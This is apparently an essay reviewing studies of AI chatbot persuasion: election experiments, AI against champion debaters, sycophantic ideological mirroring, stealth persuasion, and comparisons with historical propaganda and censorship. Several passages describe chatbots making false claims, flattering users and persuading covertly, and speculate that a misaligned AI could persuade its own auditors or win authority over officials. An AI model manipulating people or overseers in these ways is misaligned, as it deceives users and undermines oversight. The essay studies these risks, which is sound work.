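Rand was also a senior author of a study by Lin and colleagues that *Nature* published on the same day. It tested chatbots during real election campaigns, where people tend to have firmer opinions than they do on a random policy issue. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, the team recruited 2,306 US citizens and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to their stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Because the design combines personalisation, interactivity and information, it cannot show how much each contributed. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

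Talking to a chatbot that favored a candidate raised support for that candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). About a third of the chatbot's effect remained a month later.

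The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants. Science News reports that a chatbot arguing for the less favoured candidate moved people about 10 points there. A further test, with only about 500 people, covered a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and produced the largest shift of all, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. One possible reason is that the issue was less familiar. By 2024, Americans had been arguing about Trump for years, whereas few people in Massachusetts probably had long-held views on psychedelics policy. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. If familiarity is the reason, AI persuasion would be stronger on fairly new questions, such as how much authority to give AI systems, than on ones people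 have already argued over.

A shift of a few points rarely changed how someone planned to vote. Rand said that about one in 25 Americans, and one in ten Canadians and Poles, reported a different voting intention after the chat, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate but didn't change their view of their own candidate.

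Here too, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies and found that it ranked ahead of emotional appeals and direct calls to vote. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false ones, despite instructions to be truthful.

### Against people who are good at persuading

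Most of these experiments compared AI with silence or a written message, but past regimes also used people. The Soviet Communist Party, for example, sent agitators into factories to talk politics with workers, who could ask them questions. Several researchers who worked on the *Science* paper, at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, therefore tested AI against skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

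In the first three, each person rated one of ten British policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Software randomly assigned either a human or one of several leading AI models as the partner, without revealing which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the results for each group of humans.

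| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans were skilled and had good reason to try hard. Only about the top tenth of the tournament's 1,154 entrants faced the AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned bonuses based on how close they came to the AI's results. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour. No human had a higher estimated effect than the AI. The best, a coached debater, came within 4.0 points. Among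 people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

For the coaching test, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also look at any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second. (The 4.6 in the table pools several experiments.)

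The researchers then held the AI to about the same length and speed as the debaters. Debaters had written 54-word replies in about 95 seconds each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. People rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, though it also seemed more human to them. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very closely.

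This result helps explain the AI's advantage, since an AI can persuade more than a person by delivering more material, even without being good at reading people. The advantage might therefore shrink in a spoken conversation, because nobody can listen to 300 words in a second. But a slowed AI still matched champion debaters who had days to prepare, and few regimes could have staffed their factories with persuaders that skilled.

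It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The claims' accuracy seems to have mattered little. People who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

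The fourth experiment tested behaviour. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to either a canvasser or an AI, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation 6.6 pence above the control group's, and the AI raised it 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

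Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus some months later, and those who had talked to the AI gave no more than others.

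The participants were online volunteers, and their persuaders were strangers who could only type. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of the humans in the study. It is also unclear whether people would sit through such conversations outside a paid experiment.

### What personalisation does in ordinary products

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI which side to argue. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, but they do learn about their users. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how this affects political answers in the last days before the November 2026 US midterms. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked ChatGPT the same election questions through each person's account, twice with memory on, so that the model could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with it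 off. Repeating the questions showed how much the answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing which setting had produced it.

Memory slightly changed the slant of ChatGPT's answers. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers with memory moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. They were at least one point closer to that party in 19% of cases and at least one point further away in 14%. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from which points the answer emphasised, so a user would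 have had trouble noticing it. These results are preliminary, and the shift for Republicans alone was too small to be statistically clear.

Models can shift much further when they know which side the user is on. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to rate 112 statements about Brazilian politics on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements formed 56 pairs, each with one left-wing and one right-wing statement. Each model was tested under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a user who identified with the left, and with a user who identified with the right. All 21 moved towards the user's declared side. With no information, 20 leaned left on the researchers' scale, some only slightly. When the user was on the right, most leaned right instead. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's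 GPT-5 Nano moved the most, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B moved the least. Model size did not explain the difference.

The gap between the two studies probably comes from their methods. The Brazilian team stated the user's politics in the prompt and asked for only a verdict, using a developer interface with no memory of past chats. Princeton CITP examined full answers in the ChatGPT product, which had only the information it had picked up about the user, so its small effect is the better guide to what people were reading. The Brazilian result shows how far answers could slant if assistants had detailed information about their users' politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) supports that result, finding that a user's stated ideology shifted models' positions much more than hints such as race, age or education.

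Arguing with a chatbot can make it mirror the user more often. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared how often models mirrored the user on 38 topics when the user asked a direct question and when the user argued a position. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rate rose from 34.2% with direct questions to 94.7% with argument. This is the reverse of the persuasion experiments, because the longer conversation moves the model towards the user's position.

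A likely cause is that developers train models on people's feedback, the practice that worried Barnes. They have people compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Zanoni Dias, one of the Brazilian researchers, told La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, that it is hard to separate pleasing the user from giving a correct answer.

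### Agreeing with everyone and teaching everyone one thing

A doctrine pulls a population towards one position, whereas an assistant that agrees with each user leaves people roughly where they were, perhaps more certain and further apart. Under a dictator, such an assistant would agree with both his supporters and his opponents, so it would do little to win acceptance for anyone's rule.

Mass propaganda also creates common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. Everyone who heard Hitler on the radio knew that the neighbours had heard him too. The Syrian cult and the Chinese propaganda campaigns worked partly in this way. A private chat does not show anyone what the neighbours are hearing. Constant agreement from an AI might even embolden dissidents. Dias compares the effect to social media, where a person sees only posts that agree with him and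 concludes that everyone does. In a village like Kuran's, a person who believed that everybody shared his complaint might be the first to speak.

Even so, a ruler could use an AI's agreement to prepare people for later persuasion. Dias told Deutsche Welle, in remarks carried by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, that one system might validate opposite positions for different users, each of whom takes the answer as an independent assessment. In the same article, the behavioural scientist Zakary Tormala said that people tend to see AI as more objective than another person and less intent on persuading them. Someone whose assistant had agreed with them for years would trust it a great deal, and its controller could use that trust to persuade them on the few subjects the controller cared about. The assistant could place an unwelcome message among welcome ones chosen for each user. Tormala's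 research also suggests a benign use, because people were more willing to consider opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them.

The Brazilian data suggest how doctrine and flattery could coexist. The models shifted most on the economy and security, and least on democratic institutions, corruption and justice. Soares and colleagues suspect that companies' safety training makes the models' positions steadier on those subjects. If so, a government that controlled the training could presumably make the models hold firm on other subjects, such as its own right to rule, and leave them to flatter users about everything else. A misaligned AI could do the same without controlling anyone's training, by agreeing with people about politics, which might not matter to it, and holding firm only on how far they should trust AI.

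### Why the numbers do not compare with those for radio and schools

The AI's 13-point effect can't be compared directly with the effects of Nazi radio or Rwandan broadcasts because the studies measured different things. The historical studies counted votes, party members, denunciations and prosecutions for murder, or recorded the beliefs of people in old age. The AI experiments recorded positions on a scale and gifts of up to £1. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that about one person in eight moved from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and these would have very different political consequences.

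The two kinds of study also define exposure differently. The radio studies compared whole districts or villages, so their estimates include people who never listened and people who heard the message second-hand from a neighbour. The AI experiments include only people who completed the conversation, and they don't measure any spread from one person to another. They might therefore miss much of what propaganda does, since much of the effect of Rwanda's hate radio came from such spread.

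Exposure to propaganda also lasted much longer. A German listener heard Nazi broadcasts for twelve years, while the people in these experiments had one or a few conversations of several minutes each. Repeated conversations might strengthen the AI's effect, or people might tire of them. Traces of Nazi schooling remained half a century later, while the AI's effect had shrunk to about 2 points within a year, but the schooling reached children and the experiments used adults.

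Political advertisements are the closest comparison, because they also try to persuade voters who are free to ignore them. The chatbots' fourfold advantage over them comes from about six minutes of attention, while a television advertisement usually lasts half a minute, so the advertisement may persuade at least as much per minute. Unlike the advertisement, though, the chat held people's attention for six minutes, at least when they were being paid.

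Participants in the AI experiments could leave early, lost nothing by disagreeing, and had no police to fear, so any change in their answers came mostly from persuasion. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what persuasion can do by itself than the historical cases, which hardly ever show it working alone. In the experiments, persuasion could move opinions on policy by several points, but most of the change disappeared within months.

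Nazi propaganda worked best on people who already leaned its way, whereas the chatbots in the experiments moved opponents the most. Part of the difference arises because someone who already rates a position at 90 out of 100 can move only 10 points further. The German studies also counted actions such as denouncing a neighbour, which sympathisers need less of a push to take than opponents do. If chatbots really can win over opponents, a ruler could use them on people whom older propaganda could not reach.

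A misaligned AI may need to persuade only a few people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that such an AI could persuade its own auditors. Auditors read AI output for hours as part of their work, so a long text exchange is normal for them. But they would also be more suspicious than the volunteers and better at checking claims, and these experiments did not test persuasion on people like them.

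## Do the persuasion effects hold outside experiments?

In the experiments where AI beat champion debaters, researchers had paid the participants to talk. A ruler would first have to get people to talk to the AI. Past propagandists also had to choose between reaching many people and talking with them. Goebbels could reach millions of homes by radio but could not answer anyone's objections, while a Soviet agitator could answer objections, but only from one roomful of workers at a time. A single AI model can hold separate conversations with millions of people on the same evening. But people still have limited time, so the advantage of scale depends on how many of them will listen.

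Mass influence takes five steps. A message has to reach people, hold their attention, change their minds, stay with them until it matters, and lead them to act. Multiplying the share of people who get through each step gives a rough estimate of the result:

people who act = people targeted × share reached × share who pay attention × share persuaded × share who stay persuaded × share who then act

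The formula multiplies the steps of persuasion, so one weak step limits the total effect. If only one person in a hundred pays attention, even a perfect persuader changes at most one mind in a hundred. The formula leaves out what listeners pass on to their neighbours, which accounted for much of the effect of Rwanda's hate radio, so it fits private chats better than broadcasts.

Most research has focused on the persuasion step. In the studies that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveyed, researchers nearly always measured opinions right after the conversation and rarely followed up. Researchers who have since followed up found that most of the effect wore off within months.

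### Three million text messages

The 2026 US midterm elections give some idea of how people respond when they aren't paid to listen. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns used AI agents to text voters. A campaign supplies its speeches and press releases, and the agent texts each voter and converses with anyone who replies. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, said the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%.

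CBS News does not report how many of these people changed their vote. A substitute is the result of the election experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which about one in 25 American participants reported a different voting intention after talking to a chatbot.

| Step | People | Share of texts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 3,000,000 | 100% |
| Conversations | 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Changed their stated vote, if 1 in 25 did | 1,400 | 0.047% |
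| Still changed a month later, if a third were | about 470 | 0.016% |

Several of these assumptions are generous. The participants in the experiment had agreed to talk to a chatbot and did so for a median of about six minutes, whereas some of the 35,000 may have sent only a message or two. The people who answer a Democratic firm's texts probably include many Democrats, whose votes the firm did not need to change. Some campaigns used the agents mainly to find out what voters cared about. The counts also come from a firm that sells the service. In Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, one of the experiment's senior authors, warned that stated intentions are not votes.

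The estimate could be too low for two reasons. Some voters probably received several texts, so the share of people who replied would be higher than the share of texts that got a reply. Santalucia also said that 10 to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, ten times the median conversation length in the experiment. But even if all 35,000 conversations had changed a vote, the number of changed votes would be only 1.2% of the number of texts, and only more replies could raise that limit.

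A smaller campaign had similar results. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. At one vote per 25 conversations, that would be 16 votes. A few hundred votes can decide an election, as 537 in Florida did in the 2000 presidential race, but a ruler who wants a whole population to acquiesce needs to sway far more people.

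The texts may be more useful for learning what voters think than for persuading them. One vendor, Convos.ai, rates each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and campaigns can read the full conversations. Santalucia recalled a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told an agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, a story she said she had never shared with anyone. She knew she was talking to a "digital assistant". In Scott's terms, she was revealing part of her hidden transcript in a conversation that politicians could read. A dictator would want access to such conversations even if the machine never changed anyone's mind.

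### What attention costs

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is the easy part, getting their attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit both harmful uses of AI persuasion and helpful ones, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

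The cost estimates he cites fit this view. Zhongren Chen and colleagues calculated that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign spends between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Writing the messages costs almost nothing, so much of the money presumably goes on finding people who will read them. The $48 estimate roughly matches the doubling of propaganda's effect that Kokotajlo had imagined from AI, but it is far from the hundredfold saving he imagined for censorship.

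These costs apply to a campaign that has to pay to reach voters. A government that controls the telephone network or the schools can already reach people, so it would save much of the money, though it would still have to hold their attention.

People do seem willing to continue a conversation once they have started one. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee, earned after two turns, yet conversations averaged seven. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still leaves open to what extent people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside a survey.

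An AI could also join arguments that people are already having. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed what covert AI accounts wrote in a discontinued experiment on a Reddit debate forum. The accounts presented themselves as sharing the other person's social identity, claimed personal experience and cited outside authorities. They disagreed more often than they flattered. Since nobody knew the accounts were machines, the novelty of talking to an AI could not attract people or put them off. But the analysis covered the accounts' tactics and did not estimate how many people changed their minds.

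### Looking for AI persuasion in an election

The midterms also tested the older, one-way kind of propaganda, now made with AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found close to 300 AI-generated advertisements by the last weekend of the campaign. Spending on them had grown from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. Republicans sponsored most of them, and the Democrats won by a landslide. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, won after one advertisement showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, won after another showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

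Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, which over 1,000 automated accounts then boosted. Saifuddin Ahmed, who researches communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach many people, though they can have more effect if an influencer or politician repeats their content.

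A lost election does not prove that the advertisements failed, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. According to CNA, many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative. The advertisements were short films that could not respond to viewers, so even if they failed, that would be weak evidence about conversational AI.

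In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) extends the point to AI persuasion in general. He notes that frontier models have out-persuaded the best available humans in experiments and that every campaign and intelligence agency can use such models. If the skill carried over to the real world, he argues, its effects should be visible by now, and he sees no evidence of them. Persuasion is one of the few hard-to-score tasks where people can compare test results with real-world effects, so he takes a gap here as a reason to doubt test results on other such tasks.

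The missing evidence is only weak evidence that the effects don't hold outside experiments. If both parties persuade equally well, their efforts may cancel out and leave the election result unchanged. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with chatbots in 2026. Covert operations are hard to count because the people they target have reason to keep quiet, as the political scientist Chong Ja Ian pointed out to CNA. An experiment with a control group can separate these possibilities in a way that an election cannot.

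### A chatbot that argues without saying so

Eight days after Tadepalli's post, the political scientist Joshua Kalla released such an experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had preregistered it, which means that he recorded his plan before seeing the results. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions over eight weeks:

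- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade
- an ordinary, unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation that was openly persuasive

The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, over ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

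Kalla's explanation is that chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion, whereas survey experiments do so by assigning participants to a conversation about politics. He concludes that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. People who use a chatbot for recipes and e-mails give it few openings to discuss economic policy. The stealth result averages over everyone in the group, including anyone who hardly mentioned the subject.

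The open conversation had a large effect, so people recruited for this study could change their minds about this policy. The stealth chatbot's small effect therefore cannot be explained by stubborn participants. But the open conversation had another advantage besides participants' attention. It came after the eight weeks, so its effect had probably had less time to fade.

The two kinds of persuasion differed in the time spent on the topic, and one chatbot also hid its purpose, which can weaken persuasion even when attention is not the problem. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used the search engine picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, about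 what chance would produce. Chatbots instructed to promote the sponsored books raised this to roughly 61%.

When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the rate fell to 40.7%, still twice what chance would produce. Telling participants about the promotion and labelling the books lowered the rate only to 55.5%. Hiding the purpose removed about half of the chatbot's advantage over chance, while Kalla's stealth chatbot had only about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion. The comparison is loose, since choosing a book is easier than giving up a political opinion. But the shoppers were already thinking about which book to pick, which may be why concealed persuasion still worked on them.

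The results suggest that persuasion loses little of its effect when it is open, as long as people are paying attention. A ruler might do better with an assistant that openly argues the government's case than with one that only hints at it, provided he can make people talk to it.

### Could the effect grow?

Eight weeks is a short time compared with the years over which regimes shaped beliefs. If the stealth chatbot's effect kept adding up at the same rate, it would match that of the single open conversation after about 85 weeks. But persuasion also fades. If a third of the accumulated effect survived each further eight weeks, the total would level off at 0.034 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or about 0.05 standard deviations. A third of the effect remained one month after the US election chats, so the share that survives eight weeks may be lower.

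This calculation assumes that each argument works separately and that listeners are passive. Someone persuaded of a view may start defending it, choose friends who share it, and need no further persuading. Children may also retain what they are told better than adults do, as the Nazi schooling results suggest. Kalla's experiment cannot show whether either of these happens.

Another reply is that developers do not build today's chatbots to persuade. That is broadly true of politics. Before the election, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate to the users whom Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited. But Kalla's stealth chatbot was built to persuade and still achieved little, so the reply works only if a future provider goes further than he did, for example by having the assistant bring up the topic itself. Users who found this tiresome could switch to another assistant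 if one were available. Companies have a motive to try, since the book experiment shows that a chatbot can sell what its owner wants to sell.

People may also come to rely on AI more. How many already do so for politics depends on how researchers ask. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Princeton centre's first report on its audit, cites surveys that put the share of American adults who had used AI for election information at 8% and 40%. In a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). These users raised the subject themselves, so the chatbot already had their attention. ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of the conversations in which users had explained their views. The Princeton audit may have found so few recommendations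 because it sent fixed questions instead of letting people talk freely.

People can absorb an AI's position while using the AI for something else. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from an AI that the researchers had biased. Their own views moved towards the AI's, and warnings before or after the task did not prevent this. These participants had to think about their issue for as long as the task lasted, whereas Kalla's users could go for days without thinking about his policy.

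Reliance at work had a larger effect. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task to complete with its coding assistant. They had to judge a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme, which required four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option each assistant would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The assistants were instructed to argue well, report the data honestly and give way if the evidence went against them.

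The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Of those who started with the opposite view, 60% changed their minds. Although 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, only 15% acknowledged this. The influence was weaker on the final question of whether to expand the programme, which 54% supported when the agent favoured it and 36% when the agent opposed it. By then the analysts had calculated results and a threshold to compare them with, though the agent's earlier advice could have affected those calculations. Anthropic deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so their influence in everyday use may be smaller.

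These results are more relevant to a misaligned AI than to a dictator. Unlike the voters, the analysts already paid attention to the agent, because using it was part of their job. An AI that wanted more authority over a company or a government department would need to influence a few hundred such people, who would already be consulting it every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends this argument. As AI becomes people's most capable adviser, they must rely on it for hard decisions, and a lie can look just as helpful as the many accurate answers it has given them. Other sources may seem to confirm the lie when they all trace back to the same AI. The post presents this as plausible in a world without safeguards, but offers a scenario more than evidence.

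### A few models and everyone's answers

Even a small effect adds up if it reaches everyone and always pushes in the same direction. If a chatbot with 200 million users shifted one person in a hundred, as Kalla's stealth chatbot did, two million people would change sides. That is over a thousand times the 1,400 in the midterm example, and the provider would not need to send any texts. Human persuaders push in different directions, so many of their efforts cancel out, but this need not happen when one model answers everyone.

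A change in one product can alter what all its users see within days. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that the Princeton team repeated its audit about a week after the vote, with 167 users and questions in the past tense. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. The change in wording may explain part of the increase. These results are preliminary, and the audit covered only ChatGPT's answers, so it cannot show whether they changed any votes.

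Outsiders can exploit the same concentration. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race the chatbots did not recognise as real. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that the chatbots would learn of the race. His purpose was harmless, but a government could plant its own material in the sources chatbots learn from without owning any of the models.

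It is less clear whether the models push everyone the same way. Nearly all the models in the Brazilian test had a left-wing slant by default, but the slant disappeared for users on the right. In both Princeton audits, personalised answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, though less clearly in the second. Flattery therefore seems, at present, to make the models' influence less uniform.

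### What schools, churches and parties could do

Past institutions were weak persuaders by the standards of these experiments. A priest reading the same homily to a whole parish could not adapt it to each doubter, and a bored teacher was less persuasive than a champion debater. Institutions made up for this by reaching many people and getting their attention, often by compulsion. An English law of 1559 fined people twelve pence for missing church on a Sunday or holy day. Nazi Germany made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory, and young people in the Soviet Union could harm their chances of a university place by staying out of the Communist youth league.

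Schools, churches and parties also had far more time to shape beliefs. A child who attends school 900 hours a year for nine years spends about 8,100 hours there. Even if only one hour in twenty covers political doctrine, that is about 400 hours, the length of some 2,700 nine-minute conversations. Churches and parties continued to influence people in adulthood, and they gave people reasons to act as believers in front of others. A couple who wanted a church wedding had to deal with the priest, and a worker who wanted promotion might have to march on May Day. Someone whose opinion changes in a private chat has no such public acts to reinforce it.

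A human ruler could put an AI tutor in every classroom and make lessons compulsory, giving a patient and well-informed persuader the hours that church and school once had. Neither the midterm texts nor Kalla's experiment tested anything like this, since both left people free to ignore the subject. A misaligned AI could not compel attendance without a government's help, but it might gain similar access if schools adopted it because it taught well.

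Thousands of hours of instruction do not guarantee conviction either. Among the Chinese students Huang studied, those who had more political education were not more satisfied. Soviet schools taught Marxism-Leninism for some seventy years, but few citizens came out to defend the state in 1991.

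## What if people can still hear the other side?

Most of the rulers in the historical cases tried to silence their rivals, but people today are much harder to cut off from other views. Someone who doubts what one AI tells her can ask another company's AI, read a newspaper, or run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on her own computer. This is a reason for optimism, because a persuader with rivals risks exposure whenever he lies. But some past populations could also hear the other side, and hearing it did not always turn them against their rulers.

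### West German television

East Germany walled its citizens in, but 85 to 90% of them came to watch West German television regularly. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found that these broadcasts increased support for the East German regime. Scholars and policymakers had widely believed that the broadcasts undermined communism by showing people a richer and freer country next door.

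They compared the Dresden district, where distance and hills blocked most of the West German television signal, with seven districts that received it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers could have misled them, because people who already disliked the regime may have chosen to watch more. In Dresden 64% of the people surveyed never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts. Dresden resembled those districts in housing, jobs and spending, and in how people had voted in 1946, before television arrived. A state youth institute surveyed the 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in the winter before the Berlin Wall fell.

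Watching West German television raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. It also raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, and that this nightly escape from queues and slogans made the regime easier to tolerate.

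The respondents may have hidden their real opinions, though this would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden hid more or less than people elsewhere. Applications to emigrate are harder to fake, since applying could cost a person her job. Within the Dresden district, counties with no signal averaged 6.03 applications a year per 1,000 residents, against 2.82 in counties with at least a partial signal. That comparison covers only 16 counties, but officials had noticed a similar pattern. When residents of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials asked the state to let it stay, reporting that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the Politburo lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

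The regime fell about a year later, and foreign television may have done it some harm by then. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes Less is More*, studied the weeks before the 1989 revolution, when state television was hiding the scale of the emigration crisis. Viewers who could detect the falsehoods by comparing them with West German reports disapproved of the censorship. But Kern matched counties with and without West German television and found no support for the common view that it had spurred the protests, according to The Monkey Cage (2011). These findings are compatible, because viewers can know the state is lying without becoming more likely to protest.

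### Beijing students with an open internet

China blocks many foreign news sites, but people can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing to either ordinary censored internet or free tools for bypassing censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of the students who received the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites.

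Some students also received four months of encouragement through newsletters about foreign websites, followed by news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. American subscribers spend about 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's site. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed later paid for access themselves. Chen and Yang infer that students had stayed away because they underestimated the value of uncensored news, and probably not because of fear.

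Reading foreign news changed these students' minds. They trusted the government 21.3% less than students without access, were gloomier about the economy, and were more likely to want political change. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. Little of this spread to other students. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if her roommate read foreign news and knew about it. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship would survive if many more students had free access, but not if all of them received both access and encouragement.

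The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why censorship can work even when some information gets through. She distinguishes three methods: fear, which threatens punishment; friction, which makes information slower or more expensive to get; and flooding, which fills platforms with distracting material. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), she says that the Chinese government aims fear particularly at journalists and prominent social media users. For everyone else, friction is usually enough. She told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that most internet users are impatient, so small differences in convenience can greatly change what they read.

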